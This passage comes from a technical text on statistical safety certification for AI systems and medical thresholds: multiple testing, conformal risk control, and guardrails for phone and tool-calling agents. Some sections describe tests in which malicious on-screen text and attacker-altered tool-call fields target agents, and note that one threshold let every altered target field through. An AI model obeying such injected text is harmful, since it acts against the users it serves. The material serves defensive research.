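$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{b-1}}{\sqrt{b}} + 2\,\frac{t_{m-1}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

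Here $b$ is the number of samples in a training batch, $m$ is the number in the safety test, and $t$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's t distribution with the degrees of freedom shown. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These factors make the margin wider than the one in the safety test, because a model optimised many times against the same data looks safer than it is.

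The safety test then uses the held-out samples. The model passes if

$$\bar{C} + t_{m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ costs. This bound is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed, but Hoeffding's inequality can replace it when costs have known limits.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with $\tau = 0$, $\delta = 10\%$ and resampled training sets of 1,000. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised 10%. However, every candidate was safe and passed its safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

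In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 samples, reserved 4,000 for the test, and tightened the threshold in steps from 0 to −12. Their method met all five thresholds. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no safety test, met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. With only one run per threshold, this is weak evidence. The extra caution doesn't seem to have made the answers less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

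The guarantee applies to the cost model's score, which may not track real harm. The score's zero point is also arbitrary, because the cost model learns only from differences between answers, and adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, present an algorithm that also learns only from preferences but has probability at most $\delta$ of returning a policy worse than the initial one under the true, unobserved reward. They tested it on simulated control tasks.

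### Several candidates on the same cases

Now suppose the user tests $K$ candidates on the same $n$ cases. For each candidate $j$, the test starts from the hypothesis that it is over budget, $R(\pi_j) > \alpha$. If harm is 0 or 1 and $X_j$ cases end in harm, the p-value is

$$p_j = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le X_j\big).$$

A candidate's p-value is the probability that a policy exactly at the budget would do at least as well as the candidate did. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is within budget. An over-budget policy has a p-value of 5% or less with probability at most 5%, and the same holds for any other threshold. Testing $K$ candidates gives $K$ chances of a false pass. Three common ways of setting the threshold keep the probability of certifying *any* over-budget candidate to at most $\delta$, even when the candidates' errors overlap.

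The **Bonferroni correction** certifies every candidate with $p_j \le \delta/K$. Each bad candidate passes with probability at most $\delta/K$, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the probability that any bad candidate passes is at most $\delta$.

**Holm's step-down procedure** compares the smallest p-value with $\delta/K$, the next smallest with $\delta/(K-1)$, and so on, certifying candidates until a p-value exceeds its threshold. To see why this is valid, suppose that $m$ candidates are bad. Just before the procedure first certifies a bad one, all $m$ are uncertified, so the threshold is at most $\delta/m$. An error therefore requires at least one of the $m$ bad candidates to have a p-value of $\delta/m$ or less, which has probability at most $\delta$.

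**Fixed-sequence testing** orders the candidates before the test cases are examined, then tests each one in turn at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. Because the order is fixed in advance, that is one particular candidate, so the probability of certifying any bad candidate is at most $\delta$.

This example uses five separately trained systems, with $n = 500$ and $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$. Before the test, the user orders them from A to E by how safe they seemed in training. Each cell on the right gives the threshold and the result.

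| System | Harmful cases | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0100, pass | 0.0100, pass | 0.05, pass |
| B | 13 | 0.0055 | 0.0100, pass | 0.0125, pass | 0.05, pass |
| C | 14 | 0.0108 | 0.0100, fail | 0.0167, pass | 0.05, pass |
| D | 16 | 0.0343 | 0.0100, fail | 0.0250, fail | 0.05, pass |
| E | 22 | 0.3121 | 0.0100, fail | not reached | 0.05, fail |

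Holm's procedure certifies every policy that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni here. Fixed-sequence testing does best in this example because the user guessed the order correctly. If the order had started with E, fixed-sequence testing would have certified nothing.

With a Bonferroni correction, the number of harmful cases allowed per candidate falls slowly as more candidates are tested. On 500 cases, a lone candidate may do harm in 16, each of 5 candidates in 13, each of 100 in 10, and each of 1,000 in 7. The decline is slow because binomial probabilities fall steeply in the tail. For five candidates, the limit of 13 in 500 is 2.6%, somewhat stricter than the 3.0% allowed when 100 cases are used to choose one candidate and the other 400 to test it. But that single test is useful only if the 100 search cases pointed to a good candidate.

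In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of testing into a general method for choosing a trained model's settings. The user lists the possible settings, computes a p-value for each, and applies any procedure that limits the chance of a false certification. With probability at least $1-\delta$, *every* certified setting is within budget. The user can therefore choose the best-performing certified setting using the same calibration cases without invalidating the guarantee.

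The method also handles graded harm. For harm between 0 and 1 with a calibration average of $\hat R_j$, a valid p-value is

$$p_j = \min\Big\{ e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_j,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\,\mathbb{P}\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R_j\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

with $h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The second term is the binomial p-value, with a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ as the price of allowing values between 0 and 1. If there are several kinds of harm, each with its own budget, the user takes the largest of a setting's p-values, and needs no further correction for the number of harms.

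Fixed-sequence testing did much better than Bonferroni in the experiments, where there were often a thousand or more settings and neighbouring ones behaved alike. When the best place to start is unclear, the user can start from several points and divide $\delta$ among them. The user can also learn a good order from a separate part of the data. A bound that holds for all settings at once performed poorly because it must cover even those the user would never choose.

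### StepCOPS: propose, then certify

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) combines a data split with Holm's procedure to choose among 24 language-model policies, made from six models, two system prompts and two ways of sampling the output. Three other language models graded each answer from 0 to 100. The score was the median grade minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest grades, so disagreement among the graders lowered it.

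A good average can hide rare but very bad answers, so StepCOPS looks at the lower tail. For each candidate, it seeks a floor that at most 10% of answers score below. In other words, the floor should be no higher than the 10% quantile of the candidate's scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score all candidates on a proposal split of 4,000 prompts. For each candidate $k$, propose the 7.5th percentile of its scores as the floor $c_k$. Aiming below the 10th percentile leaves some room for error.
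2. Score them again on a certification split of 2,500 fresh prompts, and count the scores $X_k$ that fall below $c_k$.
3. Compute $p_k = \mathbb{P}(\text{Binomial}(2500,\,0.10) \le X_k)$. If a floor is too high, at least 10% of scores fall below it, so $X_k$ is unlikely to be much under 250.
4. Apply Holm's procedure to the 24 p-values with $\delta = 5\%$, and choose the candidate with the highest certified floor. If no certified floor reaches a minimum set in advance, abstain.

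With probability at least 95%, all the certified floors are valid, including the chosen candidate's. The proof treats the floors as fixed after the proposal split has been used, so the proposals can come from any rule. The prompts must be independent, but the candidates' scores on the same prompt can depend on each other in any way.

Shihab and colleagues give an example in which Holm's procedure leads to a different choice than Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's threshold is $0.05/24 = 0.00208$. The ninth smallest p-value, 0.00186, is below it, but the tenth, 0.00289, is not. Holm's procedure compares the tenth with $0.05/15 = 0.00333$ and so certifies that candidate, a Llama model with a safety-aware prompt, which had 209 of 2,500 scores below its proposed floor of 62.4. StepCOPS chose this candidate because its floor was the highest certified.

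Over 500 trials, the chosen candidate's floor was valid 96.4% of the time. The average certified floor was 62.4, which is 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni on the same proposals. StepCOPS also certified more candidates per trial than Bonferroni (10.8 compared with 7.4) and abstained in fewer trials (2.4% compared with 5.6%). Because it focuses on the tail, StepCOPS usually chose a candidate with an average score of 78.6 and a 10% quantile of 65.1. The candidate with the best average score, 82.4, had a 10% quantile of only 49.6.

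These figures are hard to reconcile with the procedure. With 4,000 independent prompts, the true share of scores below a proposed floor should be about 7.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A floor is invalid only if that share is at least 10%, which is six standard errors away, so coverage should be almost 100%. A similar calculation suggests that about 21 of the 24 floors should pass even the Bonferroni test, not 7.4. Strong dependence between prompts might explain the difference, but it would also violate one of the theorem's assumptions. The proof doesn't rely on the experiment, and Holm's procedure can never certify fewer floors than Bonferroni, but the 1.5-point gain may not carry over to other data.

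A floor also does not directly bound expected harm. The lowest 10% of answers could all score 0, so a floor of 62.4 guarantees an average of only $0.9 \times 62.4 = 56.2$, far below the 78.6 observed. A user who wants to limit average harm would do better to test the average directly, as in Learn then Test.

### Why an ordered family needs no correction

When more caution never adds harm, sorting the critical levels makes the search free for harm that is 0 or 1. Bates and colleagues prove the same for graded harm, in their work on risk-controlling prediction sets. They start from an upper bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ that is valid for each level *separately*,

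$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\lambda) \le \hat R^+(\lambda)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

and choose the lowest level from which the bound stays within budget all the way up:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\big\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda') < \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\big\}.$$

The proof uses a level $\lambda^*$ at which expected harm is exactly $\alpha$. If expected harm at the chosen level exceeds $\alpha$, that level must lie below $\lambda^*$, because expected harm never rises with caution. But then the rule required the bound at $\lambda^*$ to be below $\alpha$, the true expected harm there, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Although $\lambda^*$ is unknown, it doesn't depend on the calibration sample, so only the bound at $\lambda^*$ has to hold.

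This is fixed-sequence testing that starts from the most cautious level. Because the family is ordered, every level past the first bad one is at least as harmful, so stopping there doesn't lose any good policies, as it might in an unordered list. The proof requires only that expected harm never rise with caution, so harm on individual cases may still do so.

The choice of bound affects how cautious the system has to be. For harm that is 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which gives the stricter rank in the running example. For graded harm they recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, because it is tighter when the variance is low. If a policy did the same harm in every case, the calibration average would equal the expected harm, and a large safety margin would be unnecessary. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which underlies the p-value for graded harm above, does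 not use the variance and would add the margin anyway.

### Three ways to set a threshold in oncology

Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, compare ways of choosing a threshold when this order is only approximate. A trial of gentler treatment might enrol only low-risk patients. A model predicts each patient's chance of surviving a given number of months, and the trial enrols those for whom it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The requirement is that at most 10% of *enrolled* patients die within that time, with $\delta = 10\%$.

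This event rate doesn't have to fall as the threshold rises. A higher threshold removes patients from both the numerator and the denominator, and if the patients it removes happen to be survivors, the rate among those who remain goes up. Sesia and Svetnik tried three methods on a grid of 200 thresholds:

- **Pointwise:** compute a separate 90% bound for each threshold, and take the lowest threshold whose bound is within budget.
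- **Uniform:** do the same with wider bounds that hold for all thresholds at once.
- **Sequential:** use fixed-sequence testing from two starting points, predicted survival of 90% and 95%, and move towards lower thresholds until a bound exceeds the budget. Each path uses half of $\delta$.

The pointwise method resembles the rule of Bates and colleagues, but it doesn't require all higher thresholds to pass as well. It therefore has many chances to select a threshold that passes by luck.

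The researchers measured how often each method went over budget by simulating survival times for 7,000 real patients with advanced lung cancer. Each of 100 repetitions used 1,000 patients for calibration. At a horizon of three months, the pointwise method went over budget about 19% of the time, nearly twice the 10% allowed. The other two stayed within 10% at every horizon. The guarantees are approximate because some patients leave the data before their outcome is known and most of the bounds rely on large samples.

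They then applied the methods to the patients' actual records. The table gives the average number of patients selected from a test group of 1,000:

| Horizon | Pointwise | Uniform | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 | 705 | 740 |
| 3 months | 446 | 195 | 346 |
| 6 months | 76 | 9 | 17 |
| 9 months | 5 | 2 | 0 |

At three months, sequential testing selected 77% more patients than the uniform bounds, with the same kind of guarantee. The pointwise method selected even more, but only because it doesn't account for the search over candidate policies. At longer horizons, few patients are at low enough risk, and the advantage of sequential testing becomes unreliable. At six months, it selected any patients in only 12% of the data splits, compared with 29% for the uniform bounds. It also did worse than the uniform bounds in simulations when calibration data were scarce. One noisy estimate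 near the start of a path is enough to end the search, even if lower thresholds would have passed.

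## Conformal risk control: a guarantee on average

A high-probability guarantee protects the user from an unlucky calibration sample, but it makes the policy more cautious. In the running example, it allows 16 harmful calibration cases, compared with 24 under the average guarantee. Conformal risk control provides the average guarantee for any bounded harm, including graded harm, that never increases as the policy becomes more cautious.

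### When the average is the right target

Suppose one health service runs the 1,000 offices from the earlier example and is responsible for their total harm. Some offices draw samples that understate harm and end up over budget, others draw samples that overstate it and end up under budget, and these errors largely cancel. The long-run rate of harm at one office has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, but the standard deviation of the mean rate over 1,000 independent offices is only about 0.03 points.

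The stricter rank would lower the mean rate to about 3.4% but cause more handovers, even though the service had decided that 5% was acceptable. A high-probability guarantee also doesn't by itself keep the mean rate within budget. In the earlier example, the mean rate could reach 9.75%.

The same reasoning applies to a company that recalibrates every week for years. It is weaker when a single calibration is used for a million cases, since all of them depend on the same draw of calibration data. The average guarantee still bounds the expected total harm. That is enough for someone who counts every harmful case equally and is indifferent to risk, but perhaps not for someone who has to answer for that one policy.

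*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) measures how much less cautious a system can be when its harm is bounded only on average. The system labels the objects in photographs, and harm is the share of objects it misses. With 1,000 calibration images, conformal risk control needed an average of 2.93 labels per image, compared with 3.57 for a high-probability method based on Hoeffding's inequality and 3.04 for the paper's own method, which uses a tighter bound and is designed for 95% confidence. Most of the difference between 2.93 and 3.57 therefore comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, and bounding harm only on average reduced the number of labels by less than 4%.

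### The rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest caution level that satisfies a corrected budget:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average harm on the $n$ calibration cases at level $\lambda$. If no level satisfies the condition, the user deploys the highest one.

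The left-hand side is the average harm over $n+1$ cases if the next case does the maximum harm $B$. Multiplying both sides by $n+1$ and subtracting $B$ limits the total calibration harm to $\alpha(n+1) - B$. In the running example, this limit is $0.05 \times 501 - 1 = 24.05$, so the rule allows up to 24 harmful cases. If harm is graded between 0 and 1, the total can be up to 24.05, however it is spread over the cases.

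The reserve $B/(n+1)$ cannot exceed the budget $\alpha$, so $n \ge B/\alpha - 1$. With $B = 1$, this is the same minimum as for the quantile bound. If a missed stroke counts as a harm of 100 and the budget is an average harm of 1, the minimum is 99 cases, even if strokes are very rare.

A user who sets a separate budget for each of several kinds of harm can compute a level of caution for each and deploy the highest. Every kind of harm then stays within its budget, because more caution never adds harm. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies the rule to language models and gives safety violations, factual errors, response time and cost as examples of what it can limit.

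### Why the rule works

The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with a level the user could compute only if they knew the harm on the next case. It assumes that the harm curves $H_1(\lambda), \dots, H_{n+1}(\lambda)$ are exchangeable, never rise with $\lambda$ and never exceed $B$. It also assumes that harm at the highest level is at most $\alpha$ in every case, and that the curves are continuous from the right, so a limit on harm that holds just above a level also holds at that level.

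1. **Define the imagined level.** Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest level at which the average harm over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$:

$$\lambda' = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} H_i(\lambda) \le \alpha\Big\}.$$

2. **Show that $\lambda' \le \hat\lambda$.** The rule assumes that the next case does harm $B$, and its actual harm is no larger. Any level that satisfies the rule therefore also satisfies the condition for $\lambda'$. If no level satisfies the rule, $\hat\lambda$ is the highest level, and $\lambda'$ can't be above it.

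3. **Use monotone harm.** Since $\hat\lambda$ is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$, it does no more harm on the next case: $H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda) \le H_{n+1}(\lambda')$.

4. **Use exchangeability.** Shuffling the $n+1$ cases doesn't change $\lambda'$. Suppose we know the set of $n+1$ harm curves but not which one belongs to the next case. Then $\lambda'$ is fixed, and the next case is equally likely to have any of the curves, so

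$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_{n+1}(\lambda') \mid \text{the set of curves}\big] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} H_i(\lambda') \le \alpha.$$

5. **Average over the possible sets.** This gives $\mathbb{E}[H_{n+1}(\lambda')] \le \alpha$, and step 3 then gives $\mathbb{E}[H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$.

We can't apply step 4 directly to $\hat\lambda$, because $\hat\lambda$ depends on the calibration cases but not on the next one, so shuffling the cases could change it. The proof uses monotone harm to get from one level to the other. Without monotonicity, expected harm can come arbitrarily close to $B$. Angelopoulos (2026) addresses this problem in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The guarantee doesn't require independence, and it holds even when the calibration sample is 500 of the 501 names in a hat, where the binomial calculation failed.

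### How much of the budget the rule uses

A rule that always chose the highest caution level would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how close expected harm comes to the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}$$

if the cases are independent, harm is never negative, and no particular level has a positive probability of being one where a case's harm jumps. With 500 cases, a budget of 5% and a maximum harm of 1, expected harm is between 4.6% and 5%.

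One $B/(n+1)$ of the gap is reserved for the next case, which may do no harm. The other comes from jumps in the calibration harm. As the caution level falls, a single case can raise the total by as much as $B$ at once, so the rule may have to stop before using the whole budget. The factor of 2 can't be improved for graded harm in general, but for 0-or-1 harm the gap is at most $1/(n+1)$.

The gap was also small in the experiments. A system that outlined polyps in images of the gut, calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels, missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits. In a question-answering task with 2,500 calibration questions and a target of 0.3, the average was 0.2996.

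The gap can be much larger if many cases share the same jump. For example, a system that reports confidence only in steps of 10% has few levels to choose from, and the next less cautious one may be far over budget. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of the unused budget. The method calculates how much a rule leaves unused on hypothetical samples that include the next case, then lowers the caution accordingly. Repeating this step leads to admissible rules, meaning no other valid rule improves on them uniformly. Under the conditions of the lower bound, any such improvement can raise expected harm by at most $2B/(n+1)$, so the gains should be largest in small samples or where many cases share jumps.

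### The mean and the quantile

When harm is 0 or 1, the rule chooses the same level as the quantile of critical caution levels. Since a case is harmful exactly when its critical level is above $\lambda$, the rule's condition becomes

$$\frac{\#\{i : c_i > \lambda\} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

which is the same as requiring at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ critical levels to be at or below $\lambda$. The lowest level that meets this requirement is $c_{(k)}$ with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which is rank 476 in the running example.

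With graded harm, the two methods can give different answers. The quantile method needs a tolerable harm $q$ and a tail share $\gamma$ with $q + \gamma(B-q) \le \alpha$, and it counts the cases above $q$, ignoring how far above they are. Suppose that, at some caution level, 100 of the 500 cases have a harm of 0.2 and the rest have none. The total is 20, which is below 24.05, so conformal risk control accepts the level. The quantile method rejects it for every permitted choice of $q$ and $\gamma$, because $q$ can't be above 0.05, so all 100 cases exceed it, and the method allows at most 24.

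The reverse never happens. If the quantile method accepts a level at which $m$ cases exceed $q$, then $m + 1 \le \gamma(n+1)$, and the corrected average harm is at most

$$\frac{(m+1)B + (n-m)q}{n+1} \;=\; q + \frac{m+1}{n+1}(B-q) \;\le\; q + \gamma(B-q) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

So conformal risk control is never more cautious than the quantile method when both aim to bound average harm.

The quantile method is better for someone who cares mainly about severe harm. Conformal risk control weighs 120 cases with a harm of 0.2 the same as 24 cases with a harm of 1. A user who would accept the first but not the second can redefine harm as 1 when it exceeds $q$ and 0 otherwise, and apply the same rule. The original harm then doesn't need a known maximum.

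### Phone agents: CORA

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One model proposes each step. Another, the Guardian, scores the step's risk from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal and the screen. The agent takes the step if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a third model, the Diagnostician, recommends dropping the step, asking the user to confirm it, or rethinking it.

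Each proposed step is a case. A step is harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, such as disclosing private data or granting an unintended permission. The label depends only on what is visible at that step. $H$ is 1 if a step is harmful and the agent takes it, and 0 otherwise. A lower threshold blocks more steps and never adds harm, so the rule picks the highest threshold that meets the corrected budget.

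Feng and colleagues collected steps by running agents in a sandboxed phone environment. With 1,075 held-out steps and a budget of 5%, the rule gave a threshold of 0.952. The agent took 89.95% of the steps, and 26 of all the steps (2.42%) were both harmful and taken, half of the 52 that the rule allows. Tied risk scores could explain the gap, if the next higher threshold would have let many harmful steps through at once.

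These figures seem to describe the Guardian alone. In a test that included the Diagnostician, at the same threshold, the agent took 93.30% of steps, and 5.67% of all steps were both harmful and taken, which is over budget. This is probably because the Diagnostician released some steps that the Guardian had blocked. If both tests used the same 1,075 steps, it released about 36, of which about 35 were harmful. For the guarantee to cover the whole system, the user would have to calculate harm from the final decision, after the Diagnostician.

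Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 tasks written by people to include harmful requests, malicious on-screen text and opportunities for costly mistakes. These were the results for CORA and for AutoGLM, an existing phone agent, without any safeguard:

| | AutoGLM | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 44.44% | 79.80% |
| Harmful steps taken, as a share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful steps taken, as a share of steps taken | 6.42% | 5.34% |

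The paper calls the share of steps taken the "goal achievement rate", but this share doesn't measure whether the agent achieved the goal. The budget applies to the second row, although the paper also describes it as a limit on the third row, the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. CORA's 4.37% is within 5%, but the rule doesn't guarantee this, because the test tasks came from a different source than the calibration steps. On 150 matching harmless tasks, the system called the Diagnostician for 0.42% of steps, compared with 19.23% on the harmful ones, so the safeguard rarely interrupts ordinary use.

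Steps from the same episode tend to be alike, so 1,075 steps carry less information than 1,075 independent cases. Feng and colleagues keep related episodes in the same part of the data, which prevents leakage between training and testing but doesn't make the calibration steps independent. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, face a similar problem with other AI agents and suggest either keeping one random item per episode or treating each episode as one case and scoring it by its worst item.

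### One unlucky calibration sample

Snell and Griffiths object to average guarantees with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. An astronaut leaving for Mars would take little comfort from a confident statement about the average life of an imaginary population of similar vehicles, because the astronaut wants to know whether *this* vehicle will last. A hospital likewise wants to know about its own treatment rule. In the photo-labelling task, conformal risk control exceeded its target risk in 43.76% of calibration draws.

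Most overshoots are small if the cases are independent and there are enough of them. In the running example, the probability that the long-run rate of harm exceeds 8% is below 1%, and it shrinks as the calibration sample grows. With only 19 cases and a budget of 5%, the rule allows no harmful calibration cases, yet the long-run rate can still exceed 10% with a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. An office with so few cases has good reason to want something stronger than a guarantee on average.

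Snell and Griffiths show how close the two kinds of guarantee are mathematically. They use the same upper bound on expected harm as Coppens and Patrinos, which moves every future case up to the top of its gap between calibration harms. Each gap contains a share $1/(n+1)$ of cases on average, so the mean of this bound is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i(\lambda) + B\Big),$$

which is the left-hand side of the conformal risk control rule. Conformal risk control keeps the *mean* of the bound within budget. Snell and Griffiths keep its 95th percentile within budget instead, which is how they reached 3.04 labels per image. With 1,000 calibration images, this protection cost so little that a user who depends on a single calibration would have little reason to go without it.

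### Kinds of case that fare badly

Low average harm can also hide a group that fares badly, as in Vovk's example of men and women. Under either guarantee, a group that makes up a share $p$ of all cases can have an average harm as high as $\alpha/p$ while the overall average stays within $\alpha$, because the other cases may involve no harm.

Rahman and colleagues study AI agents that act by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and text of an email. Outside text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it shouldn't determine who receives a payment. They criticise CORA for controlling the action as a whole. Fields that set the target of an action made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so an overall budget of 1% would allow unwanted changes in about 8% of target fields. In one of their tests, a single threshold kept the overall rate of harm at 2.9%, well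 within the 10% budget, but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

Their solution is to apply the rule separately to each kind of field, with a separate threshold and budget for each. With $n_r$ calibration cases of kind $r$, the smallest budget the rule can meet is $1/(n_r+1)$, so a budget of 1% requires at least 99 cases of that kind. Fields for passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration sample, so the researchers pooled them with other high-risk fields. The guarantee then covers only the pool's average, which can again be within budget even when the expected harm to credentials is above it.

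Separate thresholds also made the agents less useful. In replays of recorded runs from six models, agents completed 27.4% of tasks under a single threshold and 9.9% under separate ones when the system rejected every flagged call. When the system instead replaced flagged values with trusted ones, agents completed 35.0% and 25.2%. Part of the difference is due to the separate thresholds' stricter budgets, which were 1% or 2% for the riskiest fields, compared with 10% for the single threshold.

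### A risk budget for each input

Separate thresholds work only if the user knows in advance which kinds of case to separate. Sometimes the relevant difference is just that some inputs are harder than others. A single threshold then protects easy inputs more than necessary and hard inputs too little. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, address this by changing the setting that the rule calibrates:

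1. On separate training data, fit a model that predicts the harm on an input $x$ at each caution level $\lambda$.
2. For any risk budget $a$, give each input the lowest caution level at which its predicted harm is at most $a$. Hard inputs get higher levels than easy ones.
3. Use conformal risk control to find the largest $a$ that keeps the corrected average harm on the calibration sample within $\alpha$.
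4. Apply that budget, $\hat a$, to new inputs.

The average guarantee still holds no matter how poor the predictions are. A smaller $a$ never lowers the caution level for any input, so the new policy family is ordered. The user also fixes this family before looking at the calibration sample.

Protection for each input depends on how well the model predicts harm. If the model underestimates the harm on input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon(x)$ at any caution level, and the cases are independent, the expected harm on that input is at most $\hat a + \varepsilon(x)$. Some dependence on a model is unavoidable, because no distribution-free method can guarantee coverage for every input from a finite sample without allowing trivial answers. The bound also depends on $\hat a$, which can be larger than $\alpha$ if easy inputs can't use their full share of the budget.

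Marcondes e Resende and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks and five real ones, with a target of 10%. They divided the test cases into groups, mostly by difficulty, and measured the average harm in the worst-off group. These are the results for the real tasks, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Worst group, single threshold | Worst group, ReCIRC | Change in size of predictions |
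|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps | 39.4% | 10.9% | 45% larger |
| Assigning topics to texts | 17.2% | 11.4% | 3 times as large |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 18.5% | 29% smaller |
| Predicting insurance costs | 20.2% | 12.8% | 29% smaller |
| Predicting properties of superconductors | 14.6% | 13.3% | 12% smaller |

Letter recognition stayed far above 10% because every prediction contains at least one letter. Easy inputs therefore cause almost no harm even at the lowest caution level, so hard inputs can cause more harm without the average exceeding its limit. The superconductor result is exploratory because the researchers used the outcomes to choose the groups.

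An earlier method, *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024), learns a threshold for each input directly. In the polyp task, it lowered the worst group's risk to 11.5%, with outlines 30% larger than those from a single threshold. It didn't help with insurance costs.

Average harm in the polyp task was about the same with a single threshold (9.2%) as with ReCIRC (9.6%), so the larger outlines don't help someone who cares only about the average. They are worth having if it matters that patients with hard-to-read images would otherwise bear most of the misses.

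## When more caution does not always mean less harm

Conformal risk control assumes that more caution never adds harm in any case. In the running example, this is true only because cases handed over to a person count as harmless. If the person's mistakes count too, more caution adds harm in the cases where the person does worse than the system. The same problem arises whenever caution means taking a different action instead of doing nothing. For example, a doctor who avoids a risky drug usually prescribes another drug, which also has side effects.

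The way a user measures harm can also break the assumption. Suppose a user deletes every claim in a language model's answer whose confidence score is below a threshold, and measures harm as the share of the remaining claims that are false. If the answer has four claims and only the one with the highest score is false, raising the threshold removes the three true claims one by one. Harm rises from 25% to 33%, 50% and 100%, then drops to 0 when no claims are left. A similar problem arises when the user limits the share of *actions* that are harmful, as in the oncology trial, where a stricter threshold could remove survivors.

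### How conformal risk control fails

Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a counterexample when they introduced the method, and Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out its size. A family has $m$ settings, plus a top setting that does no harm. At each of the $m$ settings, a case is harmful with probability $p > \alpha$, independently of what happens at the other settings. Only the top setting is within budget, but the rule chooses the lowest setting that *looks* acceptable, and each of the $m$ settings has a chance of passing by luck. If that chance is $q$, expected harm is

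$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^m\big).$$

With 500 calibration cases, a budget of 5% and $p = 8\%$, a setting passes if at most 24 cases are harmful, which has probability 0.33%. Expected harm is 2.3% with 100 settings, 5.1% with 300 and 7.7% with 1,000. If $p$ is close to 1, expected harm also comes close to 1 with enough settings, although the number needed is enormous.

In this example, *expected* harm is $p$ at every setting but the last, so it never rises with caution, although harm on individual cases goes up and down. The average guarantee therefore requires harm to be monotone on every case, whereas the high-probability rule of Bates and colleagues doesn't require this because it searches from the most cautious setting and stops at the first failure.

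Angelopoulos and colleagues also proposed replacing a case's harm at each setting with the highest harm it has at that setting or any more cautious one. This new harm never increases with caution and is never below the real harm, so the guarantee on average harm holds exactly. But a case that goes wrong at one very cautious setting counts as harmful at every less cautious setting, so the rule may have to be far more cautious than necessary.

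### The price of searching a finite grid

Aldirawi and colleagues leave harm as it is and calculate how much the search can cost. They assume that the cases are independent and that the top setting's expected harm is within budget. Conformal risk control over $m$ settings then has expected harm of at most $\alpha + D$, where

$$D = B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

The excess is of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. This rate is provably the best possible for this rule, because for some distributions the excess is that large, up to a constant.

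A user who subtracts $D$ from the budget in advance gets an exact guarantee, provided that the top setting meets the reduced budget. With 100 settings and $B = 1$, $D$ is 8.0 percentage points for 500 cases, 2.5 for 5,000 and 1.8 for 10,000. In the running example, the correction would use up the whole 5% budget.

The researchers tried the methods on a system that detects objects in photographs. Harm combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target of 0.33, and repeated the test on 3,000 random splits:

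| Method | Splits with harm above target | Detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, uncorrected | 48% | 5.1 |
| Each case's harm raised to its worst | 2% | 12.6 |
| Budget reduced by $D$ | 1% | 8.7 |

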